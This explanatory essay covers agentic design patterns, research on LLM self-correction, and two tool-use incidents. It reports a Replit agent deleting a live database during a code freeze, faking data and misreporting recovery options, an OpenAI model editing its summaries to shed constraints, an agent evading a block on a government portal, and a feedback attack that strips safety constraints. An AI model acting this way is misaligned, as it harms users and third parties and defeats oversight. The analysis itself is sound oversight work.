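# Agentic design patterns and their risks: reflection, tool use, planning and multi-agent collaboration

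## The four patterns and the loop they share

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. On its own, it answers once and stops. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses actions, receives their results and continues until it ends the task or reaches a limit. Agentic design patterns are reusable ways of arranging model calls, tools and memory so that a model works in several steps.

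The best-known list of agentic design patterns has four entries and comes from Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI. He published it in the company's newsletter, The Batch, in March 2024 and covered each pattern in a separate letter over the following weeks. Most people at the time used models in a single pass, which Ng compared to writing an essay without a backspace key. He thought that letting models go over their work repeatedly might bring more progress that year than the next generation of models. As evidence, he cited a coding benchmark on which an older model working in a loop had outperformed a newer model working without one.

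*Agentic Design Patterns Part 1* (Ng, 2024) defines four patterns. In reflection, the model examines its own work and looks for ways to improve it. In tool use, the model uses tools such as web search or code execution to gather information, take action or process data. In planning, it makes a plan with several steps to reach a goal and carries it out. In multi-agent collaboration, several agents split up a task and discuss it, aiming for a better solution than one agent would reach.

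### The loop

Underneath all four sits much the same machinery. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide that Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024 for the company behind the Claude models, describes agents as typically just "LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". Written out, the loop goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the program around the model, hands the model its context: the task, a description of each tool, and the steps and results so far.
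2. The model writes either an answer or a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the inputs for it.
3. If the model wrote an answer, the loop ends.
4. If it wrote a tool call, the harness runs the named software with those inputs.
5. The harness adds the result to the context and returns to step 1, unless the agent has reached a limit on turns, time or cost.

Ng described a tool call in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 3, Tool Use*, his letter of 3 April 2024. Someone asks a chat system for the best coffee maker, and the model writes a string such as `{tool: web-search, query: "coffee maker reviews"}`. Ordinary software scans the model's output for such strings, runs the search when it finds one, and passes the results back to the model as more text. In sample code from Microsoft, the program does this by adding the result to the list of messages, labeling it as coming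 from a tool, and calling the model again.

The model only writes requests to search, book or delete something, and the harness either runs them or doesn't. A developer who wants a person to approve certain actions can add that step before the harness runs the requests.

The loop needs very little code. In December 2025 Ng published *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, in which one model, one tool for writing files and a limit of five turns suffice to produce a playable snake game. He called the result "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable", and added that hardly any commercially useful agent worked this way yet. Most needed a good deal more code to guide them from step to step. (Some people call that code scaffolding. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a vocabulary in which terms blur as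 the field moves, while Anthropic treats an agent harness and a scaffold as the same thing.)

An agent's context is easily confused with its transcript. The context is the text that the model receives at a given step, while the transcript is the stored record of all the agent's messages, tool calls and results. They start out nearly identical, but a model can take in only so much text, so on long tasks the harness cuts or summarises the older parts of the context. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026), a survey of agent security, warns that safety instructions at the beginning can be lost this way. A supervisor may then find "ask before you book" in the transcript even though the model no longer receives it.

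### A meeting room, with each pattern added in turn

An employee needs a room for six people on Thursday afternoon. Using a single model call, she pastes the room list and the timetable into a chat window, asks which room to take, and gets the answer "Room 3, at two o'clock." This saves her some reading, but she still checks the answer, opens the booking system, reserves the room and writes to her colleagues herself.

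Reflection adds a review step. The harness sends the reply back to the model with a request for criticism, then sends the reply and criticism together with a request for a rewrite. In The Batch (2024), Ng noted that most users have told a chatbot what was wrong with its answer and got a better one, and he proposed automating that step. If the first draft names Room 3, which seats only four, the criticism may mention this and the rewrite may name Room 5 instead. The employee no longer has to read the first draft and object to it. She still does everything that involves the building itself, though, and if she pasted in last week's timetable, the review can't catch the mistake without external feedback, which is information about the answer's quality that does not come from the model. Ng suggested running tests on code and searching the web to double-check text.

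Tool use gives the model the missing information and a good deal of power to act. The harness now offers one tool that lists free rooms and another that reserves them. The model writes a call to the first, receives the list, and writes a call to the second. The employee no longer collects the data or makes the booking. Wibowo and Polyzos divide tools into those that only read data and those that change a system's state. Here that division matters more than the number of tools, because a wrong reservation takes a room away from somebody else, while a wrong lookup only wastes a few seconds.

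Then she asks the model to arrange Thursday's project review. With planning, the model writes a list of steps (find a time when all six people are free, find a room, reserve it, send invitations). The harness keeps the list, and the model works through it, revising it when a step fails. The employee no longer decides what to do next or how to respond when something goes wrong. *Agentic Design Patterns Part 4, Planning* recommends the pattern for tasks that a developer cannot divide into steps ahead of time. In it, Ng describes a live demonstration of his research agent in which the web search returned an error. The agent switched to a Wikipedia search tool, which Ng had forgotten he had given it, and finished the job.

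Ng found this beautiful, and it was as a demonstration, but the same behaviour can cause problems in an office. If no room is free on Thursday and the calendar tool can also move existing meetings, the agent might move one without having been told whether it may. Wibowo and Polyzos add that a planning agent tends to build on its early mistakes, so it produces a series of wrong actions where a chatbot would have produced a false sentence.

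Multi-agent collaboration adds further loops that exchange messages. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It might give the calendars to one agent, the rooms to another and the invitations to a third. All of them can be the same model with different prompts. According to *Agentic Design Patterns Part 5, Multi-Agent Collaboration*, each agent has its own workflow and memory and may ask the others for help. The employee no longer divides the work or carries information from one part to the next. She sees the orchestrator's summary, while the messages behind it are in several transcripts.

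Ng could get reflection and tool use to work fairly reliably. He found planning hard to predict, and multi-agent collaboration too, especially when agents interact freely and have several tools. He also wrote in April 2024 that mismanaging an AI agent does much less damage than mismanaging people, a claim that was easier to make when agents had access to so little.

### Other ways to divide the field

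Ng's list is one classification among several, and it has critics. Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Design Patterns*, regard his four as high-level strategic concepts without enough structure for an engineer to implement. They propose 12 patterns, each a solution to a specific problem between parts of an agent:

| Group | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Integrator (validates incoming information), Retriever (fetches from memory), Recorder (saves the agent's state) |
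| Cognitive and decisional | Selector (chooses and ranks goals), Planner (breaks goals into steps), Deliberator (picks the action at each step) |
| Execution and interaction | Executor (carries out actions and collects feedback), Tool Use (provides one secure interface to all tools), Coordinator (manages messages between agents) |
| Adaptive and learning | Reflector (looks for the causes of outcomes), Skill Build (turns experience into reusable procedures), Controller (monitors behaviour against ethical principles) |

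Dao and colleagues' catalogue has a counterpart for each of Ng's four patterns. Its more revealing entries are the ones he lacks, especially the Integrator and the Controller, which check what enters the agent and what it does. Ng was collecting ways to get better results, so it's unsurprising that his list has no pattern for restraining the agent. Dao and colleagues apply their catalogue to ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation, much like the bare loop above. They find that ReAct doesn't validate the observations and has no robust way to recover from failed tool calls. The diagnosis is plausible, but they didn't test it experimentally. They describe their framework as primarily conceptual and leave measuring its benefit to future work.

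Other authors count the patterns differently because their lists serve different purposes. Milosevic and Rabhi (2026), in *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, list 46: 11 for agents with narrow tasks, 22 for single agents that pursue goals, and 13 for "communities" in which people and agents hold defined roles. Google's *Developer's guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* lists eight for multi-agent systems alone, including one for a human in the loop.

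Anthropic's guide draws a distinction that applies across all these lists. In workflows, code written in advance fixes the path through models and tools, while in agents, the model directs its own process. (Such careful definition is unusual. Simon Willison, in a note also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who say "agent" assume everyone shares their definition.) One of Ng's patterns can appear in either. A harness that always asks for two rounds of criticism uses reflection but is still a workflow, because the order of steps never varies. Anthropic calls this arrangement evaluator-optimizer when one model call writes and another judges. Planning is harder to fit into a workflow, because its purpose is to let the model choose the steps.

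Who sets the order of steps probably matters more for supervision than which patterns are present. Wibowo and Polyzos place multi-agent systems on a spectrum. In a predefined workflow, each step can use only the tools the developer assigned to it, so a step that goes wrong can do limited harm, although its bad output still passes to the next step. When an orchestrator chooses the path at runtime, safety depends on the orchestrator's judgement. When agents simply respond to one another, there is no central point at which to check or halt them. Anthropic similarly advises using the simplest design that works and keeping agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

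Ng's four patterns are a useful division because each takes over a different job from a person. More detailed catalogues describe the mechanisms better, but they show this handover less clearly.

### Patterns inside the model

So far the patterns have appeared as things that a developer adds to the harness. Newer models make this picture incomplete. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, survey the change and express it in two formulas. Let π_θ be the model's policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation, with θ standing for the model's trained parameters. In an older, "pipeline-based" agent, the action a that the system takes is

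a = f_pipeline(π_θ),

where f_pipeline is the hand-written code or prompt that constrains what the model produces. In a "model-native" agent,

π_agent ≡ π_θ.

The agent's policy simply is the model's policy, and training has put the planning and the choice of tools inside it.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and developers reward the ones that succeed. Developers favour it because writing out every step of a long task for a model to imitate costs too much. Sang and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 with first bringing planning inside the model this way, and cite its successor o3 as an example of a model that learned when to call tools while reasoning. In October 2025 they still treated reflection as an emerging case, although *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese reasoning model, had already described self-verification and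 reflection that "appeared to emerge organically" during training. DeepSeek's developers had supplied hard questions, a reliable check on the answers and a lot of computing power. That model could not use a search engine or a calculator, so reflection moved inside it before tool use did.

Given the two room tools and one sentence of instruction, such a model may list the steps and check the number of seats before its first tool call, even though the harness has no code for either. An agent can therefore plan even when its harness contains no planner.

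The second formula overstates things a little. A model-native agent still only writes text, and software outside it has to run each tool call. The harness may no longer handle planning and review, but actions on the world still have to pass through it, so a supervisor has at least one reliable place to oversee the agent.

### Oversight, evaluation and three questions

Oversight is people's ability to see what an agent is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. Evaluation is testing meant to show what a system can do or tends to do, before or during its use. The same three questions about them apply to every case that follows:

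1. What could the agent do without asking?
2. What could a supervisor see, and stop in time?
3. What would a test of the system have measured?

Milosevic and Rabhi define autonomy as the ability to operate without constant external supervision. By that definition, the room-booking agent's autonomy depends more on its access than on its instructions. Wibowo and Polyzos observe that agents currently tend to act with the user's credentials. If this one does, it can do anything in the calendar that the employee can, including things she never thought of delegating, and the calendar's log may not show whether she or the agent took an action.

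A transcript may show every step and still reach a supervisor too late to stop a mistake. In *Check Out Our Course on How to Build AI Agents!*, Ng tells developers to monitor an agent's actions at each step to find the part that is failing. A developer can do that the next morning, but a supervisor needs the record before the agent sends invitations. Anthropic mentions pauses for human feedback at checkpoints, and stopping conditions such as a maximum number of turns. A pause helps if it comes before the agent makes a reservation. A turn limit ends a loop that has run too long, but it doesn't prevent a bad booking on turn two.

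In testing, what an agent reports can differ from what it has done. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The scorer, the program or model that decides whether an agent passed, should therefore check the calendar and not rely on the agent's closing message. An agent that moved a colleague's meeting to free the room would still pass, unless whoever wrote the test had thought to check the other bookings.

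## Reflection: the Reflexion system and the limits of self-correction

Reflexion, a system from March 2023, extends the reflection pattern over several attempts at the same task and carries a written lesson from each failure into the next attempt. Ng recommended it as further reading in The Batch. Developers still build Reflexion agents, and *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes one for the home. Since 2023, researchers have argued about how much of Reflexion's success came from the model's criticism of its own work.

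### How Reflexion works

Reinforcement learning normally adjusts a model's parameters, but Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, left them alone and changed only the context. Their system has an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that writes the critique. The actor and the self-reflection model are language models, and the evaluator can be one too. A run goes like this:

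1. The actor attempts the task, leaving a record of its actions and their results. This record is the trajectory τ_t, where t is the number of the attempt, counting from zero.
2. The evaluator M_e reads the trajectory and gives it a score, r_t = M_e(τ_t), which is often no more than pass or fail.
3. If the score is a pass, the loop ends.
4. If it is a fail, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the memory so far, and writes a short critique, sr_t, on what went wrong and what to do instead.
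5. The harness adds sr_t to the memory, resets the task and places the memory in the actor's context for the next attempt.

The memory usually holds between one and three critiques, and the oldest makes way for the newest.

A bare "fail" gives the actor little to work with, so the critique is meant to turn it into advice. In one run, in a text-only simulated household, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, picked up a mug at desk 1, went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its critique, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and noted that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1 and succeeded.

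Reflexion's success depends on the evaluator in step 2, and Shinn and colleagues used different evaluators for different tasks. AlfWorld is the benchmark set in text-based households, HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the other three benchmarks involve writing short programs, here in Python.

| Benchmark | Source of the pass or fail signal | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
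|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | A hand-written rule that catches repeated actions and runs of more than 30 actions | about 75% | 97% (130 of 134 tasks) |
| HotpotQA (GPT-4 with search) | Comparison with the correct answer | 39% | 51% |
| HumanEval | Tests that the model wrote | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| MBPP | Tests that the model wrote | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| LeetcodeHard | Tests that the model wrote | 7.5% | 15.0% |

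These results were striking in 2023. The AlfWorld comparison is fair, because the agent without critiques also started over whenever the rule fired. It stopped improving after six or seven attempts. The HotpotQA result is less convincing, because the harness compared each answer with the correct one and signalled whether the agent should try again. The agent never saw the correct answer, but it was told exactly when to stop, and an agent in an office doesn't get that information.

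Reflexion scored three points lower than GPT-4 alone on MBPP because too many wrong programs passed the tests the model had written. For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests, ran its code against them and submitted the code once it passed. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. A model that has misread a task can write a faulty program and then a test that expects the same faulty result.

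Shinn and colleagues also took the system apart, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them and the full system 68%. With tests but no written critique the score stayed at 60%, so the critique did contribute something. With critiques but no tests it fell to 52%. The agent couldn't tell whether its code was already right, and it went on editing code that was. (With 50 problems, eight points is only four programs, so nobody should lean on the exact sizes.)

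*Self-Refine* (2023), by Aman Madaan and colleagues, appeared in the same month and describes a system without a separate evaluator. The same model M writes, criticises and rewrites, under three different prompts. The first answer to an input x is y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x), where p_gen is the prompt for a first draft and ‖ means that the harness joins the two texts. The model then writes feedback on y₀ and uses it to revise the answer, and the loop repeats both steps until it meets a stopping condition. The examples include making a chat reply more engaging and a program faster. A model may be reasonably good at judging how engaging a reply is, but it checks its arithmetic with the same knowledge it had when it made a mistake, so it may miss the error.

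### Where Ng's 95.1% came from

In *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, Ng cited results from the HumanEval coding benchmark in favour of agent loops. He reported that GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% and GPT-4 scored 67.0% when answering in one pass, and that GPT-3.5 scored "up to 95.1%" in an agent loop.

His letter cites no paper for the 95.1%. *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024) had reported the same figure a month earlier for a debugging system called LDB. LDB starts from a finished program that fails one of the example tests in the task description. It runs the program on that test, splits the run into small blocks of code and records the value of every variable after each block. A language model then judges whether the values after each block fit the task, and rewrites the program. The cycle repeats until the example tests pass, up to ten times. The final score comes from a separate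 set of tests hidden from LDB.

For the 95.1%, GPT-3.5 did the debugging but hadn't written the programs. Zhong and colleagues took them from the public files of Reflexion, whose coding results build on GPT-4, and 91.5% of them were already correct. GPT-3.5 contributed the last 3.6 points. Debugging programs that it had written itself, it went from 73.8% to 82.9%, while GPT-4 with no debugging at all scored 87.2% in the same comparison. So the loop closed most of the gap between the two models but not all of it. (Both models start much higher here than in Ng's letter, presumably because the versions or prompts differed, which is one more reason not to line the numbers up in a single row.)

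The result still shows that a weaker model can find mistakes in a stronger system's work if it gets to see what the code does when it runs. Zhong and colleagues compared this with a method in which the model explains the program to itself line by line. GPT-3.5 also improved with that method, reaching 81.1%, but StarCoder, a much smaller model, fell from 39.0% to 38.4%. Models are bad at predicting what value a variable will have, so LDB runs the code and shows them the actual values.

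### The objection

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can recognise its mistakes doesn't give the right answer to begin with. They defined intrinsic self-correction as revision with no external feedback, and suspected that earlier studies had measured something else, because a harness that knows the correct answers can stop the loop as soon as the model gets one right, before it can change that answer to a wrong one. They tested the same models with and without this help, for up to two rounds of revision. The test sets included GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

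| Model and benchmark | First answer | Stopping when right | One round unaided | Two rounds unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |

The collapse in the last row happens because the wrong options in CommonSenseQA all sound somewhat relevant, and a request to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them. Other wordings changed the size of the losses but didn't produce gains.

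Huang and colleagues also found that *Self-Refine*'s apparent self-correction on one task came from a requirement made clear only in the feedback prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to contain all of them, and the feedback prompt then asked which were missing. In their rerun, feedback raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added the word "ALL" to the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8% of the words, and a round of feedback lowered that to 75.1%.

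Reviews also require extra model calls, which a developer could use for something else. One round of self-correction takes three calls. When Huang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K problem three times and took the majority answer, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 82.5%.

This criticism applies to Reflexion's HotpotQA result, because the test harness used the correct answers. It does not apply to the AlfWorld and programming results, where the feedback came from a rule or from tests the model wrote itself. Huang and colleagues recommend outside checks such as unit tests, search engines and calculators wherever these exist. Their claim is about reasoning, and they allow that a model may be better at noticing an inappropriate reply than a faulty deduction. Shinn's Rust experiment supports their claim, since critiques without tests made the results worse.

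### The arithmetic of a second look

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If a review spoils 5% of the right answers and corrects 20% of the wrong ones, it loses four right answers and gains four. Eight answers have changed and the extra calls have cost money, but accuracy is still 80%. A test that spoils no right answers and leads to the correction of half the wrong ones would instead gain ten, raising accuracy to 90%.

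Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the general rule. Let A be the accuracy before the review, R the share of wrong answers that it repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils. Then the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − A)R − AH.

The review helps only if R/H is greater than A/(1 − A). At 80% accuracy, it must repair wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and at 95% the ratio must exceed nineteen. So a review that was harmless on one model can lower the accuracy of a better one. With GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5% and the rates from the example, the formula gives about 91.6% after review, almost exactly what Huang and colleagues measured after one round. The match is a coincidence, since nobody fitted those rates to GPT-4, but it shows that even a low rate of spoiling can reduce accuracy. The formula also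 explains why stopping at the right answer works so well, since that sets H to zero.

The formula shows a weakness in how people test these systems, because a before-and-after score gives Δ but not H. In one of Zhang's cases, a review raised a small Llama model's GSM8K score by 25.5 points, correcting 381 answers but spoiling 44, or 19.1% of the answers that had been right. Whether that's a good trade depends on what happens to a wrong answer afterwards, and an agent may act on it.

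### What the studies of 2026 found

The most favourable evidence comes from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on six benchmarks without external feedback. The benchmarks included SAT puzzles, in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every condition in a long formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check, one condition at a time. On these puzzles, having the models review their own answers removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

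Elsewhere the gains were smaller and less consistent. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers and spoiled 13.25%, so its score fell by half a point. In Zhang's terms, it corrected about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 38% of its right ones. The same model also did worse after review in a word game called Codenames, where it changed its clue in about 99% of turns, apparently treating the option to reconsider as an instruction to change its answer. Across the parts of BBEH, Stav and colleagues found that gains tended to be larger where a solver could check an answer more easily (a rank correlation of 0.65, with checkability rated by language models). They didn't compare review with sampling several answers, so some of their gains may be possible without reflection.

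Zhang studied 29 models with openly available parameters. Reviewing their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Zhang also tried a filter, a program that decides from the first answer alone whether a review is worthwhile. On BoolQ, one model scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% when it reviewed every answer and 86.0% with the filter. On Corr2Cause, the filter prevented a gain of nearly 28 points for another model. Zhang acknowledges that the filter results are exploratory, because the surviving records don't show in every case that training and test questions were separate.

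In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had crowdworkers and five models answer the same questions twice, the second time with their first answer in front of them. On 709 maths reasoning questions, the people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. No model gained more than half a percentage point, and GPT-5.2, which they tested separately, fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. On a task that involved guessing the star rating of a film review, the people improved and all five models got worse.

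Part of that may come from the wording of the second prompt, which attributed the earlier answer to another annotator, asked the model to agree or disagree, and added that agreement wasn't required. A more neutral prompt reduced but didn't eliminate the losses on film ratings. Tao and colleagues also slightly overstate their case when they write that reflection never beat a fresh answer by a significant margin. Their table has an exception, a rise from 53.0% to 54.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions about the order of events.

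In their most useful experiment, the only external feedback the model received was whether its first answer was right. GPT-4o scored 86.5% with this feedback, compared with 79.1% when it reviewed its answers unaided. Much of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone, since the models kept at least 97% of them. Knowing that an answer is wrong is evidently a separate ability from knowing how to fix it, because the weaker models corrected only about 17% of the answers they were told were wrong. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would have corrected 33%.

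Tao and colleagues explain the failures with information theory. They argue that a second pass over the same question and the model's own answer adds no information about the correct answer, so it can't reduce the uncertainty. This seems to me too strong as a general law, and the SAT puzzles show where it fails.

A SAT formula by itself determines which answers are correct, so a second pass can do work the model left undone in the first, namely checking its answer. The argument fits the evidence much better for tasks with no such check, such as film ratings.

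Stronger models may gain less from self-correction. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found that GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its own errors on a set of maths problems, while a DeepSeek model repaired 16.7%. Li suggests that a strong model makes fewer but deeper mistakes. However, the DeepSeek model got 94% of 500 problems right, so its repair rate is based on only about five repairs among thirty errors.

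### Who checks, and who supplies the feedback

Automating a user's criticism may lose the knowledge behind it, such as how many seats Room 3 has. A Reflexion agent also decides whether to try again and when to submit. On MBPP, about one in six of the programs it submitted after they passed its tests was wrong. A person who sees "all tests passed" has less reason to check the code than one who sees an unreviewed draft. The agent could otherwise do little in these experiments, which used text worlds and programming exercises. Even so, Shinn and colleagues urge developers to run such agents in isolation, since nothing validates the code before it runs.

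Better feedback reduces this problem, but an agent that follows feedback will also follow bad feedback. Wibowo and Polyzos describe an attack in which someone inserts a comment that a plan is too safe and should be more aggressive, and the agent removes its safety constraints. They offer this as an example and didn't measure how often it works, but there is some indirect evidence of the risk. When Zhang compared five review prompts on 11 models, more forceful instructions to switch answers increased the number of correct answers spoiled by more than the number of wrong answers fixed. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which misleading feedback easily swayed models.

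Reflexion's memory could make such an attack last longer. A planted comment that finds its way into a critique returns with every new attempt until later critiques push it out, and in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* that takes three of them. The feedback need not come from an enemy, either. A test with the wrong expected value will steer an agent just as reliably, and the transcript will show an agent diligently fixing its mistakes. (If the comment arrives in a web page or an email that the agent reads, this is a form of prompt injection.)

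Defenders of the pattern can answer that a written critique, unlike a change to a model's parameters, gives a supervisor something to read. Shinn and colleagues suggest that when an agent's tool use is too hard to follow, people could monitor its reflections to check its intent before it acts. The critique appears between a failed attempt and the next one, so a harness can pause there and show it to someone.

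A readable critique may still be wrong about what happened. In the mug example, the agent's critique attributed the failure to looking for the mug before the lamp, yet on the successful attempt the agent again picked up the mug first. The critique helped because it noted that the lamp was on desk 1. A supervisor who read it would have learned where the lamp was but misunderstood why the earlier attempt failed.

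In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) built a Reflexion-style agent on an 8-billion-parameter model and required it to assign each failure to one of five categories, such as looking in the wrong paragraph or drawing a false inference. Every critique followed the required structure, but in 96 of 100 first diagnoses the agent blamed the formatting of its answer, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. Some of these diagnoses may have been correct, because the harness rejected answers over small differences in wording. But in at least one case the agent had been reading the wrong passage and noticed only on its last attempt. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% when the agent wrote its critiques freely, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

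The experiment used one small model and 100 questions, so the numbers won't carry over to larger systems, but the practical lesson probably will. A supervisor can use a critique to learn what the agent is about to try, but should check the critique's account of the failure against the test results and tool calls.

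## Tool use without an attacker: a deleted database and an opened government portal

The agents in the reflection experiments could do little harm, but tools connect an agent to things that other people rely on. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. In June 2026 an agent inside OpenAI got into non-public files on an Australian government server while looking up figures on medical spending. Both agents had ordinary tasks and no outsider interfered, so neither case involved prompt injection.

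### Replit's agent and the live database

Replit runs a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent in plain language, a practice known as vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, began using it in July 2025. Almost everything publicly known about what followed comes from his posts and a reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. As The Stack pointed out, Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't check his account against a transcript.

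The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) traces the incident through Lemkin's posts. On 12 July he described building a prototype in a few hours. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. He was three and a half days into his latest project and had run up $607.70 in extra charges. The next day he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and fake reports, and that it had lied about a unit test. When he later returned to the project, the database was gone. According to SaaStr, it had held 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's count, had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

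According to SaaStr, the agent got empty results from its database queries, "panicked" and ran commands that destroyed the data. The claim of panic comes from the agent's own explanation, written after Lemkin questioned it. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent as calling the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and claiming to have "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin had been using Replit for only about nine days. Like a Reflexion critique, such an explanation is more text from the same model and can be wrong even when it sounds contrite.

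The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of his data and that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack thought he had little excuse for believing the agent, since Replit's introductory documentation already said that a rollback covers database changes. But according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may have been guessing. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

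The damage was therefore limited. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the deleted data was real but belonged to a demo app, and that the affair cost Lemkin around 100 hours of work. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He promised a refund and a postmortem, NDTV reported, and announced several changes:

- Replit would automatically separate the database used for development from the one serving live users.
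- It would improve the rollback system, and the agent would get access to the documentation on it.
- A planning-only mode would let customers discuss changes with the agent while it had no ability to make any.

None of this was available when Lemkin next tried to impose a code freeze. On 20 July he wrote that nobody could enforce one in an app like Replit, and seconds after he posted this, the agent broke his latest freeze. SaaStr doubted that the planning-only mode would solve the problem, because once customers leave that mode to do some work, they can again only ask the agent not to touch the rest.

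### Why eleven warnings did not stop it

An instruction such as "do not change anything" is only text in the agent's context, so it makes some actions less likely without making any of them impossible. Suppose that Lemkin's warnings reduced the probability of a destructive command to p at each tool call, and that the calls are independent. Over n calls, the probability of at least one such command is

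1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the probability p of violating an instruction on any one call is one in a thousand, the probability of at least one violation in 500 calls is about 39%. For a model that follows instructions ten times as reliably, it is still about 5%. These numbers are invented, and real calls aren't independent, but a long project gives even a fairly reliable agent many chances to violate an instruction. Repeating the warning can lower p, but Lemkin couldn't reduce it to zero.

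A permission works differently from a warning in the prompt, because software outside the model enforces it. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent's sessions now connect to a development database, where it can create and alter tables freely. It can view live data only through a read replica, a continually updated copy that accepts no changes. The model may still write a command to delete the customer records, and the harness may still pass it on, but the command will reach either the development database or the replica, which will refuse it.

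In July 2025 Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live use. Lemkin didn't know this. His instructions were the only thing protecting the live data from an agent with full access to it, but he thought the system already had another safeguard.

Customers can still lose data under Replit's new arrangement. When a customer publishes a new version of an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one, so a column the agent removed can be deleted there too. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the customer to approve them, so this protection depends on the customer reading the warning. The read-only rule covers only databases that Replit manages. A customer who connects one from another provider presumably has to restrict the agent's access there.

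An instruction can also get lost when the harness summarises a long context, and the model itself may be the cause. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. The model could rewrite its instructions because they were text it helped to produce. A model can't remove a database permission by editing a summary, because the permission isn't in the context.

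### The Medicare portal

In New York on 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the second incident. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported his assurance that the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information. Medicare is the country's public health insurance programme, and the portal gives researchers aggregate statistics about it.

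Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 18 June, US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards typical of the company's public models. It tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal. The portal also blocked access to some information, but the agent found a way around the block.

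OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. These findings come from OpenAI's own review, and Albanese announced a forensic investigation with help from Australia's signals intelligence agency. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes his deputy, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". Marles also described the agent's dealings with the Institute and two other sites as entirely normal, which fits poorly with the failed attempt to access non-public data in the later chronology.

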